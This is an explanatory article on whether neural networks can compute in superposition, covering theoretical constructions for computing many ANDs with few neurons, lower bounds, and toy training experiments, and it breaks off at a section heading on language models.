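# Computation in superposition: can neural networks compute on compressed features?

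## What computing in superposition means, and the main views on it

Superposition is a way for a neural network to represent more properties of its input than a layer has dimensions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks run, use it to explain why so many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. Computation in superposition is the stronger hypothesis that a network can also compute new properties while the old ones still share dimensions, so that one layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. If networks do this widely, describing a layer one neuron at a time will miss most of what it does.

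### Features, directions and interference

A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through a nonlinear function. In most of this literature the function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A layer of d neurons produces d numbers for each input, which form a vector in d-dimensional space.

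A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or mentioning a dog. In the simplest arrangement, each feature would have its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, uses a more general arrangement in which each feature has a direction. With m features of values f₁, …, fₘ and directions w₁, …, wₘ, the layer's activations are the sum f₁w₁ + … + fₘwₘ. To recover one feature, a later layer takes a fixed weighted sum of the activations, called a read-off.

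As long as m is no larger than d, all the directions can be perpendicular and every read-off can be exact. When m exceeds d, some directions must overlap, and the read-off for one feature picks up a little of the others, an error called interference. High-dimensional geometry keeps this error small. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, on a scale where identical directions score 1, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Sparsity also limits interference, because if at most s features are active on any input, and s is small compared with m, only a few of those small overlaps add up.

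*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest example, which has two on/off features and one dimension. The layer stores the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, so it holds the single number h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) then recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second. Both outputs are correct unless both features are on, in which case they cancel and both outputs are zero. If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, the expected squared error is 2p². Keeping the first feature perfectly and dropping the second gives an error of p. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 the error is fifty times smaller. The ReLU is essential because the best linear readout of h captures only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

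### Storing features and computing new ones

The network in that example outputs the same two values it takes in, so it computes nothing new. A bottleneck that only passes features on just stores them, however efficiently it packs them.

A layer does new work when its outputs are nonlinear functions of its input features. Weighted sums don't count, because the next layer already takes weighted sums of its inputs. For example, AND is 1 when two on/off features are both on and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute it exactly as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but no weighted sum plus a constant can. The values of any such sum at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same total as its values at (1,0) and (0,1), while for AND the two totals are 1 and 0, so the sum must be off by at least a quarter in at least one of the four cases. That error is too large for later steps to rely on the result. If a later step needs (x₁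 AND x₂) + (x₃ AND x₄), the best linear substitute depends only on how many of the four features are on and loses the information about how they were paired.

A network that gives each pairwise AND its own neuron needs 4,950 neurons for 100 features. Computation in superposition means that a layer of d neurons computes m′ nonlinear functions of sparse features, with m′ larger than d, and a read-off recovers each one with small error. Definitions differ on how small the error must be and on which inputs. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) requires every read-off to be within a fixed tolerance ε of the true value on every input, though for deep networks it exempts a negligible fraction of inputs. Elhage and colleagues train on average squared error, which is a looser standard because a network can score well while always outputting zero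 for a function that is almost always zero.

Storing features also takes far fewer neurons than computing on them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Micah Adler and Nir Shavit show that representing m′ features may take only on the order of log m′ neurons, while computing m′ outputs takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons for the families of tasks they study. So showing that a model stores features densely is only weak evidence that it computes on them densely.

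### The absolute-value experiment

Elhage and colleagues spend most of their paper on storage, but they also trained a small network to compute the absolute value of each of its inputs. They chose this function because ReLU neurons can compute it in an obvious way, as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with one neuron for the positive side and one for the negative. With 3 features and 6 neurons, the network learned exactly this solution.

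They then gave the network 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features if no features shared neurons. Each input was zero most of the time and otherwise took a random value between −1 and 1. In the training loss, each feature counted 0.8 times as much as the one before, so the twentieth had about 1% of the weight of the first. The researchers varied p, the probability that a feature was active.

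At p = 1 and p = 0.3, every neuron handled a single feature. At p = 0.1, a few neurons mixed features slightly. At p = 0.03, a small number were highly mixed, and these handled the least important features. Their number grew at p = 0.01, and by p = 0.001 all 40 neurons were highly mixed. Because the network needs its ReLUs to produce an absolute value, the shared neurons were computing with features as well as storing them.

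Elhage and colleagues also described how two features can share a neuron when one matters more than the other. In their example, the first feature enters the neuron with weight 2 and the second with weight −½, and the neuron's output reaches the two answers with weights ½ and 2. A value of 1 on the first feature makes the neuron fire at 2, which gives the first answer its correct value of 1 but also pushes the second answer up to 4. A value of −1 on the second feature makes the neuron fire at ½, which gives the second answer its correct value of 1 and changes the first by only ¼. The interference therefore falls mostly on the second answer. Another neuron corrects it by pushing the second answer below zero whenever the first feature would otherwise activate it, and the ReLU on the output then sets the negative value to zero.

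Elhage and colleagues hypothesized from results like these that trained networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones. They cautioned that it was very unclear what would carry over from toy models to real networks.

Hänni and colleagues thought, with good reason, that the question was still open. The earlier models, they write, either involved almost no computation or left part of it outside superposition. An absolute value depends on only one feature, so the network never has to combine two. The models also relied on features of declining importance, which lets a network sacrifice the least important ones. Most seriously, none of them took its inputs in superposition. In the absolute-value network, each of the 100 features has its own input, whereas a layer in the middle of a deep network receives features that the previous layer has already compressed. Apollo Research, an AI safety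 organisation, similarly argues in a post that the toy model shows how to compress variables and read them out again, but not how to calculate with them in compressed form. Hänni and colleagues gave a construction that computes the AND of every pair of features, including when the inputs are themselves in superposition.

### Three views

Researchers disagree about what trained networks, and language models above all, make of this possibility.

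Some think that networks widely compute this way (the widespread view). Part of the case is that many features are extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models can have information about people with only a modest public presence, including the researchers themselves, whose names must appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens (the word-pieces that a model reads). Two such features almost never occur together, so having them share neurons barely raises the loss that training minimizes, while fitting more circuits into the same neurons can lower it. Hänni and colleagues conclude that, insofar as training pushes networks to learn as many circuits as possible, they will probably compute them in the most compressed way available.

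The other part of the case comes from memorisation. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, can supply facts about Michael Jordan, Michael Phelps and many other Michaels, but it cannot attach all of them to the token "Michael" at once. Results from sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting activations into features, suggest that the activations carry only about 30 to 100 features at a time. So the model must look up each fact when the context calls for it. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the answer "basketball" depends on "Michael" AND "Jordan" AND a request for a sport. Researchers commonly suppose that this lookup happens in the model's MLP blocks, the layers made up of neurons. If so, and if GPT-2 can supply more facts of this kind than it has MLP neurons, it must be computing more ANDs than it has neurons, which is computation in superposition.

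This is the best reason to expect computation in superposition in language models, but it is still an inference, based on the assumptions that the lookup happens in the MLP neurons and that each fact needs its own nonlinear function.

Others hold the unproven view, that such computation is possible but little evidence shows it happening. Their main objection is that proving suitable weights exist does not show that training finds them. Shi and colleagues stress this, and add that an investigator may be able to read a function off a layer's activations even though nothing later in the network uses it. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) says that until very recently there were no toy models in which the phenomenon arose through training rather than hand design, though this evidently leaves out the absolute-value network. *Compressed Computation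 is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that one apparent example probably had another explanation. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) adds that a layer much narrower than its number of features is "consistent with several mechanisms", so comparing the two numbers cannot settle the question.

Hänni and colleagues concede a good deal to this view. Their theory covers only on/off features, and they say it is an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. They also acknowledge that their whole way of looking at network computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

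The storage view goes further and holds that networks do little computation in superposition. A vector of d real numbers can take an enormous number of values, so it is unsurprising that a network can store many sparse variables in it and recover them. We can also describe the vector by its d ordinary coordinates and treat those as summaries of the sparse inputs. If the network only looks up the stored variables, the summaries are the simpler description, and the interesting computation runs on them.

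A model may also be able to use one low-dimensional operation where it seems to need thousands of separate functions. For example, a single linear map might take the direction for each athlete to the direction for that athlete's sport. The model would then not need a separate AND for each pairing of athlete and sport. This would weaken the argument from memorisation but not remove it, because the model must still tell Michael Jordan apart from other Michaels and other Jordans, and a weighted sum does that only roughly.

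Supporters of the storage view can argue that it covers even Hänni and colleagues' construction. Each neuron responds when at least two features from a random subset are on, so d such tests describe the layer completely. When d equals m, listing the inputs to each neuron takes on the order of m^1.5 entries, ignoring logarithmic factors, while listing which neurons are used for each pair of features takes m². By that measure, the description without superposition is shorter. The objection is that a random subset of features doesn't correspond to any property of the input that a person would recognise. If the next layer uses particular pairs, an investigator needs to know about those pairs.

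One vocal critic of superposition held the storage view until 2024, then partly gave it up after reading the first write-up of that construction. The critic had expected general computation on packed variables to be nearly impossible, or at least far more cumbersome than it turned out to be. After reading the write-up, the critic tentatively expected that better-performing versions exist, but still had reservations about whether errors stay under control from one step to the next and whether anyone would find such algorithms in real networks.

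The views differ on three questions. The first is whether a layer can compute in superposition when its inputs are already in superposition, and how many neurons that takes. If it takes too many, the storage view becomes more plausible, regardless of what training rewards. The second is whether training finds such solutions or instead gives some functions a neuron each and ignores the rest. The third is whether language models, whose features nobody knows in advance, work this way.

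## Can it be done, and how many neurons does it take?

Neural networks can compute in superposition, at least in theory. The standard demonstration is the universal AND task, in which one layer must compute the AND of every pair of m on/off features. Hänni and colleagues' construction needs far fewer neurons than there are pairs, because each neuron helps compute many of the ANDs and each AND uses many neurons.

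Any on/off function of two features is a weighted sum of the features, their AND and a constant. XOR, for example, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is on, equals x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂). So once the features and their pairwise ANDs are all readable, a later layer can compute any such function of any pair by taking a weighted sum.

### How the neurons share the work

Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs, chosen by flipping a biased coin for each input. Every connection has weight 1, and the neuron has a bias of −1. Its output is then 0 if at most one of its connected inputs is on, 1 if two are on, 2 if three are on, and so on.

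One such neuron is not very informative, since any two of its inputs could have made it fire. But to find the AND of a particular pair of inputs, we can average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. If both inputs are on, all of those neurons fire. Otherwise, a neuron fires only if it is connected to other active inputs, which is uncommon because the inputs are sparse.

With m = 1,000 inputs, d = 10,000 neurons and a 0.1 probability that any input connects to any neuron, each pair of inputs shares about 100 neurons (10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1). When three inputs are on, the average output of those shared neurons depends on whether the pair is among them. If both members of the pair are on, each shared neuron outputs 1, plus another 1 if it is also connected to the third active input, which happens a tenth of the time, so the average is 1.1. If only one member is on, each neuron outputs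 1 for each of the other two active inputs it is connected to, which averages 0.2. If neither is on, a neuron outputs something only if it is connected to at least two of the three active inputs, and the average falls to 0.03. A cut-off of about 0.6 separates the first case from the other two. The same 10,000 neurons do this for all 499,500 pairs, or about 50 ANDs per neuron.

These are expected values, and some pairs do worse. With 100 neurons in the average, the 0.2 typically varies by about 0.04. But there are about 500 billion ways to choose three active inputs and a pair that includes exactly one of them, and in a few of these the accidental overlaps will be much larger. A proof that covers every pair on every input has to allow for the worst case. Hänni and colleagues therefore set the coin so that each pair shares about (log m)⁴ neurons, and they need on the order of (log m)⁸/ε² neurons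 for an error below ε. That number is polylogarithmic in m, meaning it grows only as a power of log m, while the number of ANDs grows as m².

### Why the read-offs need a margin

Hänni and colleagues require every read-off to be within ε of the feature's value on every input, and they call this ε-linear representation. In symbols, |rₖ · a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε, where a(x) is the layer's activations on input x, fₖ(x) is the value of feature k and rₖ is its read-off vector.

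A more common standard is linear separability, which only requires that some weighted sum always be higher when the feature is on than when it is off. The gap can be arbitrarily small, which makes the feature hard to compute with. In Hänni and colleagues' example, the activations are two numbers between −1 and 1, and each feature is on when its number is positive. Both features are linearly separable. But changing the first number from 0.001 to −0.001 turns its feature off while barely changing the output of a layer with finite weights, so no read-off from that output can be close to 1 before the change and close to 0 after it.

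Three ReLUs can make this AND separable by computing the smaller of the two numbers, which is positive exactly when both numbers are. Hänni and colleagues are therefore wrong to make the stronger claim that no layer can do this, but the error matters little because the margin would still be too small for later steps to rely on.

ε-linear representation avoids this problem. If two read-offs are each within ε of their features' true values, a neuron that adds them and subtracts 1 computes the AND of the two features to within 2ε.

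### Packed inputs and many layers

So far each input has had its own dimension, but in the middle of a network the inputs share dimensions. Hänni and colleagues handle this by giving the m features nearly perpendicular directions and building the step that reads off each feature into the layer's input weights. Each neuron then receives the same sum as before, plus a little interference from every feature. Their theorem for this case gives a width of about √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. (The paper's abstract gives m^(2/3) for the single layer, but the theorem is stronger.) A layer can therefore have fewer neurons than input features, and far fewer than the ANDs it computes.

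Computing through many layers is harder, because if each layer can double the error, a deep network soon loses the signal. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each layer of ANDs with an error-correction layer, which relies on the true feature values all being 0 or 1. It assigns each feature a random set of about √(d/s) neurons, with a random sign for each neuron. It reads the features from the incoming activations, adds +1 or −1 to the neurons of each feature that is on, and rounds every neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. ReLUs can do the rounding. For instance, 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3) is 0 whenever x is below 1/3 and 1 whenever x is above 2/3. Rounding removes any interference smaller than 1/3, leaving only the interference from the new code, which is about √(s/d) up to a logarithmic factor.

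The rounding works only if the interference reaching each neuron is below 1/3, and this requirement determines the width. The following estimate treats s as fixed and ignores logarithms. Each neuron belongs to the sets of about m/√d features, and each of these features contributes a reading error of about 1/√d with a random sign. These errors partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of their number and comes to about √m/d^(3/4). Keeping the sum small requires d to be about m^(2/3). The full theorem covers circuits with m gates per layer, polynomially many layers and at most s active values at every stage. A network of width about m^(2/3)·s², with twice as many layers as the circuit, reproduces the circuit's output on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Equivalently, for small s, a network of width d can run a circuit of width about d^1.5.

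### Random weights are enough for reading

The subsets don't have to be designed, because Hänni and colleagues also prove that a layer with random Gaussian weights and no biases makes all the pairwise ANDs readable, again with a width polylogarithmic in m.

The read-off for a pair of inputs adds the outputs of neurons whose weights from the two inputs have the same sign, and subtracts the outputs of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. If one of the inputs is off, the sign of its weight doesn't affect the neuron's output, so the added and subtracted parts cancel on average. If both are on, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite signs partly cancel. The ReLU turns this into a difference in average output. With weights of standard deviation 1 and no other inputs on, the same-sign neurons average about 0.80 and the opposite-sign neurons about 0.33. Rescaling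 that difference to 1 gives the AND.

A random layer also works on packed inputs, and better than the designed subsets do, because a corollary allows m to be any fixed power of d. Hänni and colleagues take this as a sign that real networks may well use something like their construction. The evidence is weak, because the theorem shows that suitable read-offs exist for someone who knows the weights, and a random layer has no later layers that depend on those read-offs.

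### How far any construction could go

Adler and Shavit show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that any construction needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons to compute m′ outputs. Their proof counts tasks. Suppose a single architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of m′ pairwise ANDs, depending only on how we set its weights. Different lists require different behaviour, and therefore different weights. There are at least m′! (m′ factorial) such lists, and telling that many apart takes log₂(m′!) bits, or roughly m′ log m′, so the weights must hold at least that much information. A network with a fixed number of d-by-d weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight holds on the order of d² bits, so d² must be at least on the order of m′ log m′.

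For a million ANDs, the count is about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is 2.3 million weights, so a network with one square weight matrix needs at least about 1,500 neurons. The bound still holds, up to a constant factor, if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction (less than half) of the inputs in question, because enough lists differ from one another on most of those inputs.

Adler and Shavit nearly reach this limit with a construction that uses about √m′ · log m′ neurons and a constant number of layers, with both inputs and outputs packed. Hänni and colleagues give each input its own random set of neurons, but for most inputs this construction gives a set to each output instead. Both of an output's inputs feed its set with a bias of −1, so the set fires when both are on. (Researchers have since reported the same arrangement in small trained networks.) The network then averages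 over each set, writes the results into a new packed code and rounds off the leftover noise. The outputs are exact, so one block can follow another indefinitely. An input that feeds very many outputs would activate too many sets, so the construction gives each such input its own set.

The universal AND construction is consistent with the lower bound, even though it computes about m²/2 ANDs with a polylogarithmic number of neurons and Adler and Shavit's formula gives slightly more than m. Universal AND is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to record which ANDs are wanted. Hänni and colleagues also leave the read-offs out of their neuron count. In the worked example, there are 499,500 read-offs with about 100 nonzero entries each, or some 50 million numbers. A network that must pass a particular selection of ANDs to its next layer, packed into d dimensions, has to build those read-offs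 into its weights, so the counting argument applies. This is the more realistic case for a layer in the middle of a network. The practical limit is therefore closer to d² computed functions per layer than to the much larger numbers that universal AND suggests, but it is still far more than d.

A smaller gap remains between the d^1.5 gates per layer in Hänni and colleagues' deep circuits and the nearly d² in Adler and Shavit's. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links the higher figure to thresholding after each stage. Thresholding can't be the whole explanation, because Hänni and colleagues' correction layers also round, and Shi and colleagues point out that any read-off with an error below one half becomes exact once thresholded. The codes also differ. Hänni and colleagues spread each feature over about √(d/s) neurons, while Adler and Shavit use only about log m, so each neuron in Adler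 and Shavit's construction picks up interference from fewer features before rounding. Hänni and colleagues expect the true capacity to be around d².

### Packing whole networks

AND gates are much simpler than the computations that people hope to find in language models. In *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel replaced the gates with arbitrary small neural networks and showed how to pack many of them into one large network when only a few are active on any input. Each neuron in a small network has copies on several neurons of the large one, and averaging over the copies recovers its value. Their error calculation for several layers turned out to be wrong, and Linda Linsefors and Bushnaq repaired it in *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) by assigning the copies differently. If the small networks have width w and at most z of them are active, a network of width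 d has room for about d²/(z²w²) of them, ignoring logarithms. With d = 10,000, w = 10 and z = 3, that is about 110,000 networks, compared with 1,000 if each had its own neurons. The limit is again the number of weights, since the small networks together cannot have more parameters than the large one. Most of the noise comes from active networks' signals leaking into inactive ones, whose weights are still there, and then back into the active ones at the next layer. This noise first appears in the second layer, so it is absent from single-layer toy models. The repaired version assumes that small disturbances do not affect inactive networks, but does not explain how this is achieved.

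### The cost depends on how you count errors

Even for a single task, the required width depends on what counts as success. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives exact constants for reading every pairwise AND from a packed vector of width d, with random feature directions and random sparse inputs. Each AND has its own output unit, so the result is about the width that packed inputs need, not about sharing neurons. When s is very small compared with m and each unit uses the obvious cut-off of 3/2, the expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero once d exceeds 16 s log m. If the criterion is instead that all outputs are correct with high probability, the threshold falls to 8 s log m. With the best cut-off, the two thresholds are 4 s log m and 2 s log m. The two criteria differ because the units share their inputs, so one unusually large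 interference term can make a huge number of ANDs fail together, which raises the average even if it almost never happens. In one extreme simulation, all 4,096 random trials were perfect, while the expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. All these thresholds assume random inputs; for inputs chosen to cause errors, the width must grow as s² log m.

### What the proofs assume

All the proofs about ANDs and circuits only cover features that are either on or off, and error correction depends on this restriction. The correction layer can remove noise by rounding because the right answer is always a whole number. This wouldn't work for a feature that can vary in strength by any amount. Packing small networks avoids the restriction, but only by assuming that those networks tolerate noise.

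The features must also be very sparse. Adler and Shavit prove their main construction for two active inputs, and allowing s active inputs multiplies the width by about s·2^s·log m. At s = 30, the low end of the estimate for GPT-2, the factor 2^s alone is about a billion. For the deep circuits of Hänni and colleagues, the factor is only s². But at s = 30, the width m^(2/3)·s² is smaller than m only when there are more than about 730 million features, ignoring logarithmic factors. Shi and colleagues also say that the proof for deep circuits is only a sketch.

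Finally, the theorems describe what happens as networks become very large. Shi and colleagues note that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. Taken literally with ε = 0.1, the formula for the simplest case then gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as using a separate neuron for each pair of features. The formula's estimate is clearly too high at small sizes. For 1,000 features it gives about 97 million neurons even before the division by ε², while the worked example used 10,000, though that example gives only expected values and no guarantee. The constructions show that general computation on packed features is possible, but they don't show that it saves neurons at the width of a real language model.

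## Do small networks learn it in training?

Small networks can learn to compute in superposition, but whether they do depends on the task and on how heavily the loss penalizes large errors. The constructions of Hänni and colleagues and of Adler and Shavit don't show whether training can produce such networks, because the researchers chose the weights themselves. The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues did learn to share neurons, but its features differed in importance. Much of the later debate concerns one toy model in which all features are equally important.

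### The compressed computation model

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the model in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) as a test case for parameter decomposition, a family of methods that split a network's weights into simpler parts. The model has 100 inputs and 50 ReLU neurons. Each input is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. Output i should equal xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A residual connection, which carries the inputs around the neurons and adds them at the end, supplies the xᵢ, so the neurons seem to need to compute only the 100 ReLUs.

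The result to beat is the naive solution, which gives 50 of the functions a neuron each and outputs zero for the other 50. An active input is negative half the time, and a dropped ReLU then costs nothing because its correct value is zero. When the input is positive, its square averages 1/3. The mean square of the ReLU is therefore 1/6, and a network that drops half its functions has a loss of 1/12, or 0.0833, per feature. (These figures divide the loss by the probability that a feature is active, which makes different sparsities comparable.)

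The trained model reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 features alike. Braun and colleagues took this as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons, although they suspected that compressed computation and computation in superposition might be "subtly distinct phenomena".

### Where the advantage came from

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Jai Bhagat and colleagues traced the low loss to the residual connection. The model represents its inputs as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and these directions overlap slightly. The residual connection therefore delivers each input xᵢ with small amounts of the other 99 mixed in, and the neurons have to cancel those amounts as well as compute the ReLU. Their real target is y = ReLU(x) + Mx, where the mixing matrix M holds the corrections for the overlaps.

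Bhagat and colleagues then trained networks directly on this target, which let them change M. With M = 0, the network did no better than the naive solution. When they filled M with random numbers and varied the numbers' typical size from 0 to 0.08, the loss fell almost linearly, reached its lowest point near 0.03 and then rose.

Braun and colleagues had proposed that the residual connection only helped training and wasn't the source of the improvement. If so, a network trained with mixing should keep its advantage on clean targets. When Bhagat and colleagues switched such a network to clean targets and continued training it, the loss immediately jumped to the naive level or above.

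The case of one active input at a time shows how contaminating the targets can lower the loss. The network has no biases, so doubling an input doubles every output. We can therefore describe the response to positive inputs by a 100-by-100 matrix with one column of outputs for each input. Everything passes through 50 neurons, so this matrix has rank at most 50, which means at most 50 of its columns are linearly independent. The target matrix is I + M, where I is the identity.

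With M = 0, all 100 directions contribute equally to the total, and a matrix of rank 50 misses at least half of it, so the loss cannot fall below 0.0833. Mixing makes some directions larger and others smaller, so a network that keeps the 50 largest misses less than half of the total. For random symmetric mixing and neurons that respond only to positive inputs, this reasoning gives a minimum loss of about 0.063 when the entries of M have a typical size of 0.028. Both minimums are close to the measured losses.

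The trained weights fit this explanation, because the neurons' directions lie mostly in the space spanned by M's top 50 eigenvectors. Bhagat and colleagues also built a network by hand from a factorisation of M. It beat the naive solution without any training, though it didn't match the trained network's loss or weights. They didn't fully work out how the trained network computes its outputs, and Shi and colleagues point out that the published curves come from single runs without error bars. Neither gap does much to support the original interpretation, because when inputs are sparse enough that two are rarely active together, the rank argument implies that almost no advantage is possible on clean targets.

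### Why the loss function matters

The same argument explains why squared error barely encourages networks to share neurons. With one input active at a time, no network beats the naive solution, but many match it, including ones that spread the error evenly over all the features. An error of 1 on a single output adds 1 to the loss, and errors of 0.1 on each of 100 outputs also add 100 × 0.01 = 1. When several inputs are active, sharing adds more error, because a negative input can switch off neurons used for a positive input. Separate neurons avoid this problem, which is probably why networks trained with squared error compute half the functions perfectly and ignore the rest.

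Raising the power breaks the tie the other way, in favor of sharing neurons, because sharing replaces a few large errors with many small ones. With fourth powers, the single error still adds 1 to the loss, but the hundred small errors together add only 0.01.

Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim tried this in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, at Lucius Bushnaq's suggestion. (Heimersheim worked on all three papers about the model, and Bushnaq on the first.) They removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x), and made each input active with probability 0.02. Under squared error, the network still learned the naive solution. Under fourth-power error, it learned all 100 functions about equally well. The error's standard deviation across features was about 3% of its mean, compared with almost 100% under squared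 error. Every power they tried between 2.5 and 8 gave a similarly even result.

They also worked out most of the mechanism. The weights from inputs to neurons fall into two groups, one around 0.34 and the other slightly below zero. Each feature has large weights to just 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons. These 5 to 7 neurons make up the feature's codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output layer reads each feature mainly from the neurons in its codeword.

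To test this account, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation values that one feature produced and placed them on the neurons of another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature then had the largest output. They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one weight for all connections within codewords, one for all other connections, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, while the naive solution's was about 28 times as high. Adding a constant to the outputs that the naive solution ignores reduced its loss only to 26 times the trained network's.

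The choice of codewords hardly matters. In the three-number version, designed codes in which every feature uses five neurons, and few pairs of features share many neurons, did as well as the learned codewords. Without the step that reduces overlaps, the loss was 1.7 to 2 times the trained network's. All this is strong evidence that the trained network computes in superposition, using something like the random-subset construction, although it computes ReLUs of continuous inputs rather than ANDs.

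In the network that does compute in superposition, when a single feature is active, its output is only about 81% of the correct value. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain this as a way of limiting the interference with inactive features. But by the rank argument, a 50-neuron network with this response must still typically leak at least 8% of an active input into each of the other 99 outputs. Its squared loss, the measure that started the dispute, is then at least 0.115 per feature, well above the 0.0833 of the naive solution, which ignores half the task.

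The main experiment also leaves out compressed inputs, since each of the 100 features has its own dimension. In an appendix, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compressed the 100 features into 50 dimensions before they reached the neurons. The error was still spread fairly evenly, with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean. With 1,000 features, 500 dimensions and 500 neurons, the standard deviation was 6% of the mean. These versions are closer to a layer in the middle of a deep network, but the researchers checked only how evenly the error was spread, not whether the network used the same codewords.

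For read-offs that recover their own feature at full strength, the average squared interference cannot be lower than (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), which is about 0.01 for m = 100 features and d = 50 neurons. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports that networks of this size trained with fourth-power error come within 0.06% of this floor, while those trained with squared error are more than 18 times above it. But an untrained random code comes within 2%, so being near the floor is no evidence that a network has learned anything. Training with fourth-power error does help in another way, by allowing one or two more features to be active at once before some feature becomes impossible to identify with a weighted sum and a cut-off.

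### Other tasks, other solutions

Networks trained with squared error do learn to share neurons on at least one task, universal AND. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, typically used 100 inputs, three of them active, and 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs. The squared error was weighted so that pairs with one or both inputs on counted as much as the far more common pairs with neither. The networks learned a dense circuit in which every neuron contributes to every output. Each neuron's input weights take one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. The output layer reads off each AND much as it would from a layer of random weights, by comparing the neurons whose weights from the two inputs have the same sign with those whose weights have opposite signs.

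Newgas estimates that this circuit is more accurate than the sparse construction when few inputs are active, because each read-off averages over more neurons. The experiment is too small to test this estimate properly. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the formula for the sparse construction would connect each input to about two thirds of the neurons, so the construction would hardly be sparse. It is also unclear how much the hidden layer learned. When Newgas froze its weights at random values and trained only the read-offs, a similar pattern appeared, and the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. With ten or more active inputs, training began to produce cruder solutions, such as multiplying the sum of the two inputs by 0.4.

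Adler and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks on sparse formulas made of pairwise ANDs and found a structure closer to the theory. As Shi and colleagues describe, they used the signs of the learned weights to identify channels for the outputs. Each channel is a set of neurons shared by the inputs to one output, as in Adler and Shavit's construction. The task may explain why this result differs from Newgas's dense circuit. A network that needs only certain pairs can give each one a channel, but universal AND computes every pair, so there is no selection to encode.

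Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, used a task closer to predicting text. The network received a weighted mix of a few tokens from a large vocabulary and had to give those tokens equal probability and all others none. The training loss was the KL divergence, which differs only by a constant from the usual pretraining loss for language models. Each token acquired a sparse codeword. The hidden layer appears to mark every position in the input tokens' codewords, whatever the tokens' weights. A token then gets a high score if all the positions in its codeword are marked.

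A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for testing whether an item is in a set, works the same way. It never misses a member but occasionally accepts a non-member whose positions all happen to be marked. The trained network made the same kind of mistake, and it gave a smaller share of the probability to tokens with all but one of their positions marked. Gibson could not explain why the probabilities of the correct tokens were so nearly equal, and stresses that there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters. But the result shows that sparse codewords can arise without an artificial fourth-power loss.

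### Why counting functions is not enough

A network can also handle more cases than it has neurons without computing in superposition. In the post *Computation in superposition*, two researchers who sign as Rick and Kyle studied a network that checks whether a first name and a last name belong to the same one of eight famous athletes. They first designed a solution with six neurons. Each neuron covers four athletes and fires when it receives a first name and a last name from its group. Each athlete's full name activates exactly three neurons, while a mismatched pair such as "Peyton Ruth" activates at most two, so a cut-off of 2.5 gives the right answer. The number of neurons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of athletes, and 12 are enough for 64.

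When Rick and Kyle trained a six-neuron network on the same task, a couple of its neurons worked this way. Others worked in pairs and used a different method. Each first name has a score, such as +2 for "Peyton", and the matching last name has the opposite score, −2 for "Manning". The scores of a correct full name add up to zero, so neither neuron activates. Any other combination gives a positive or negative total, which activates one of the two neurons and counts as evidence against that combination.

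Two neurons can therefore check any number of athletes, as long as no two athletes share a name. The neurons compute a single function, the distance of the total from zero, although counting one AND per athlete would make a thousand athletes look like an extreme case of computation in superposition. Their activations are the same for every correct pair, so a later layer could not use them to identify the athlete or their sport, whereas the voting neurons do preserve that information.

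The trick also fails when people share names. If "Michael" has to cancel both "Jordan" and "Phelps", those two last names need the same score. Adding Barbara Jordan, the American politician, would then make the network accept "Barbara Phelps" as well. So the trick cannot by itself explain how a language model recalls facts about people with overlapping names, but it does show that storing more facts than it has neurons doesn't prove a network computes in superposition. To tell the mechanisms apart, researchers have to examine the weights or intervene on the activations, as in the codeword swap.

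## Do language models do it, and what follows for interpretability?

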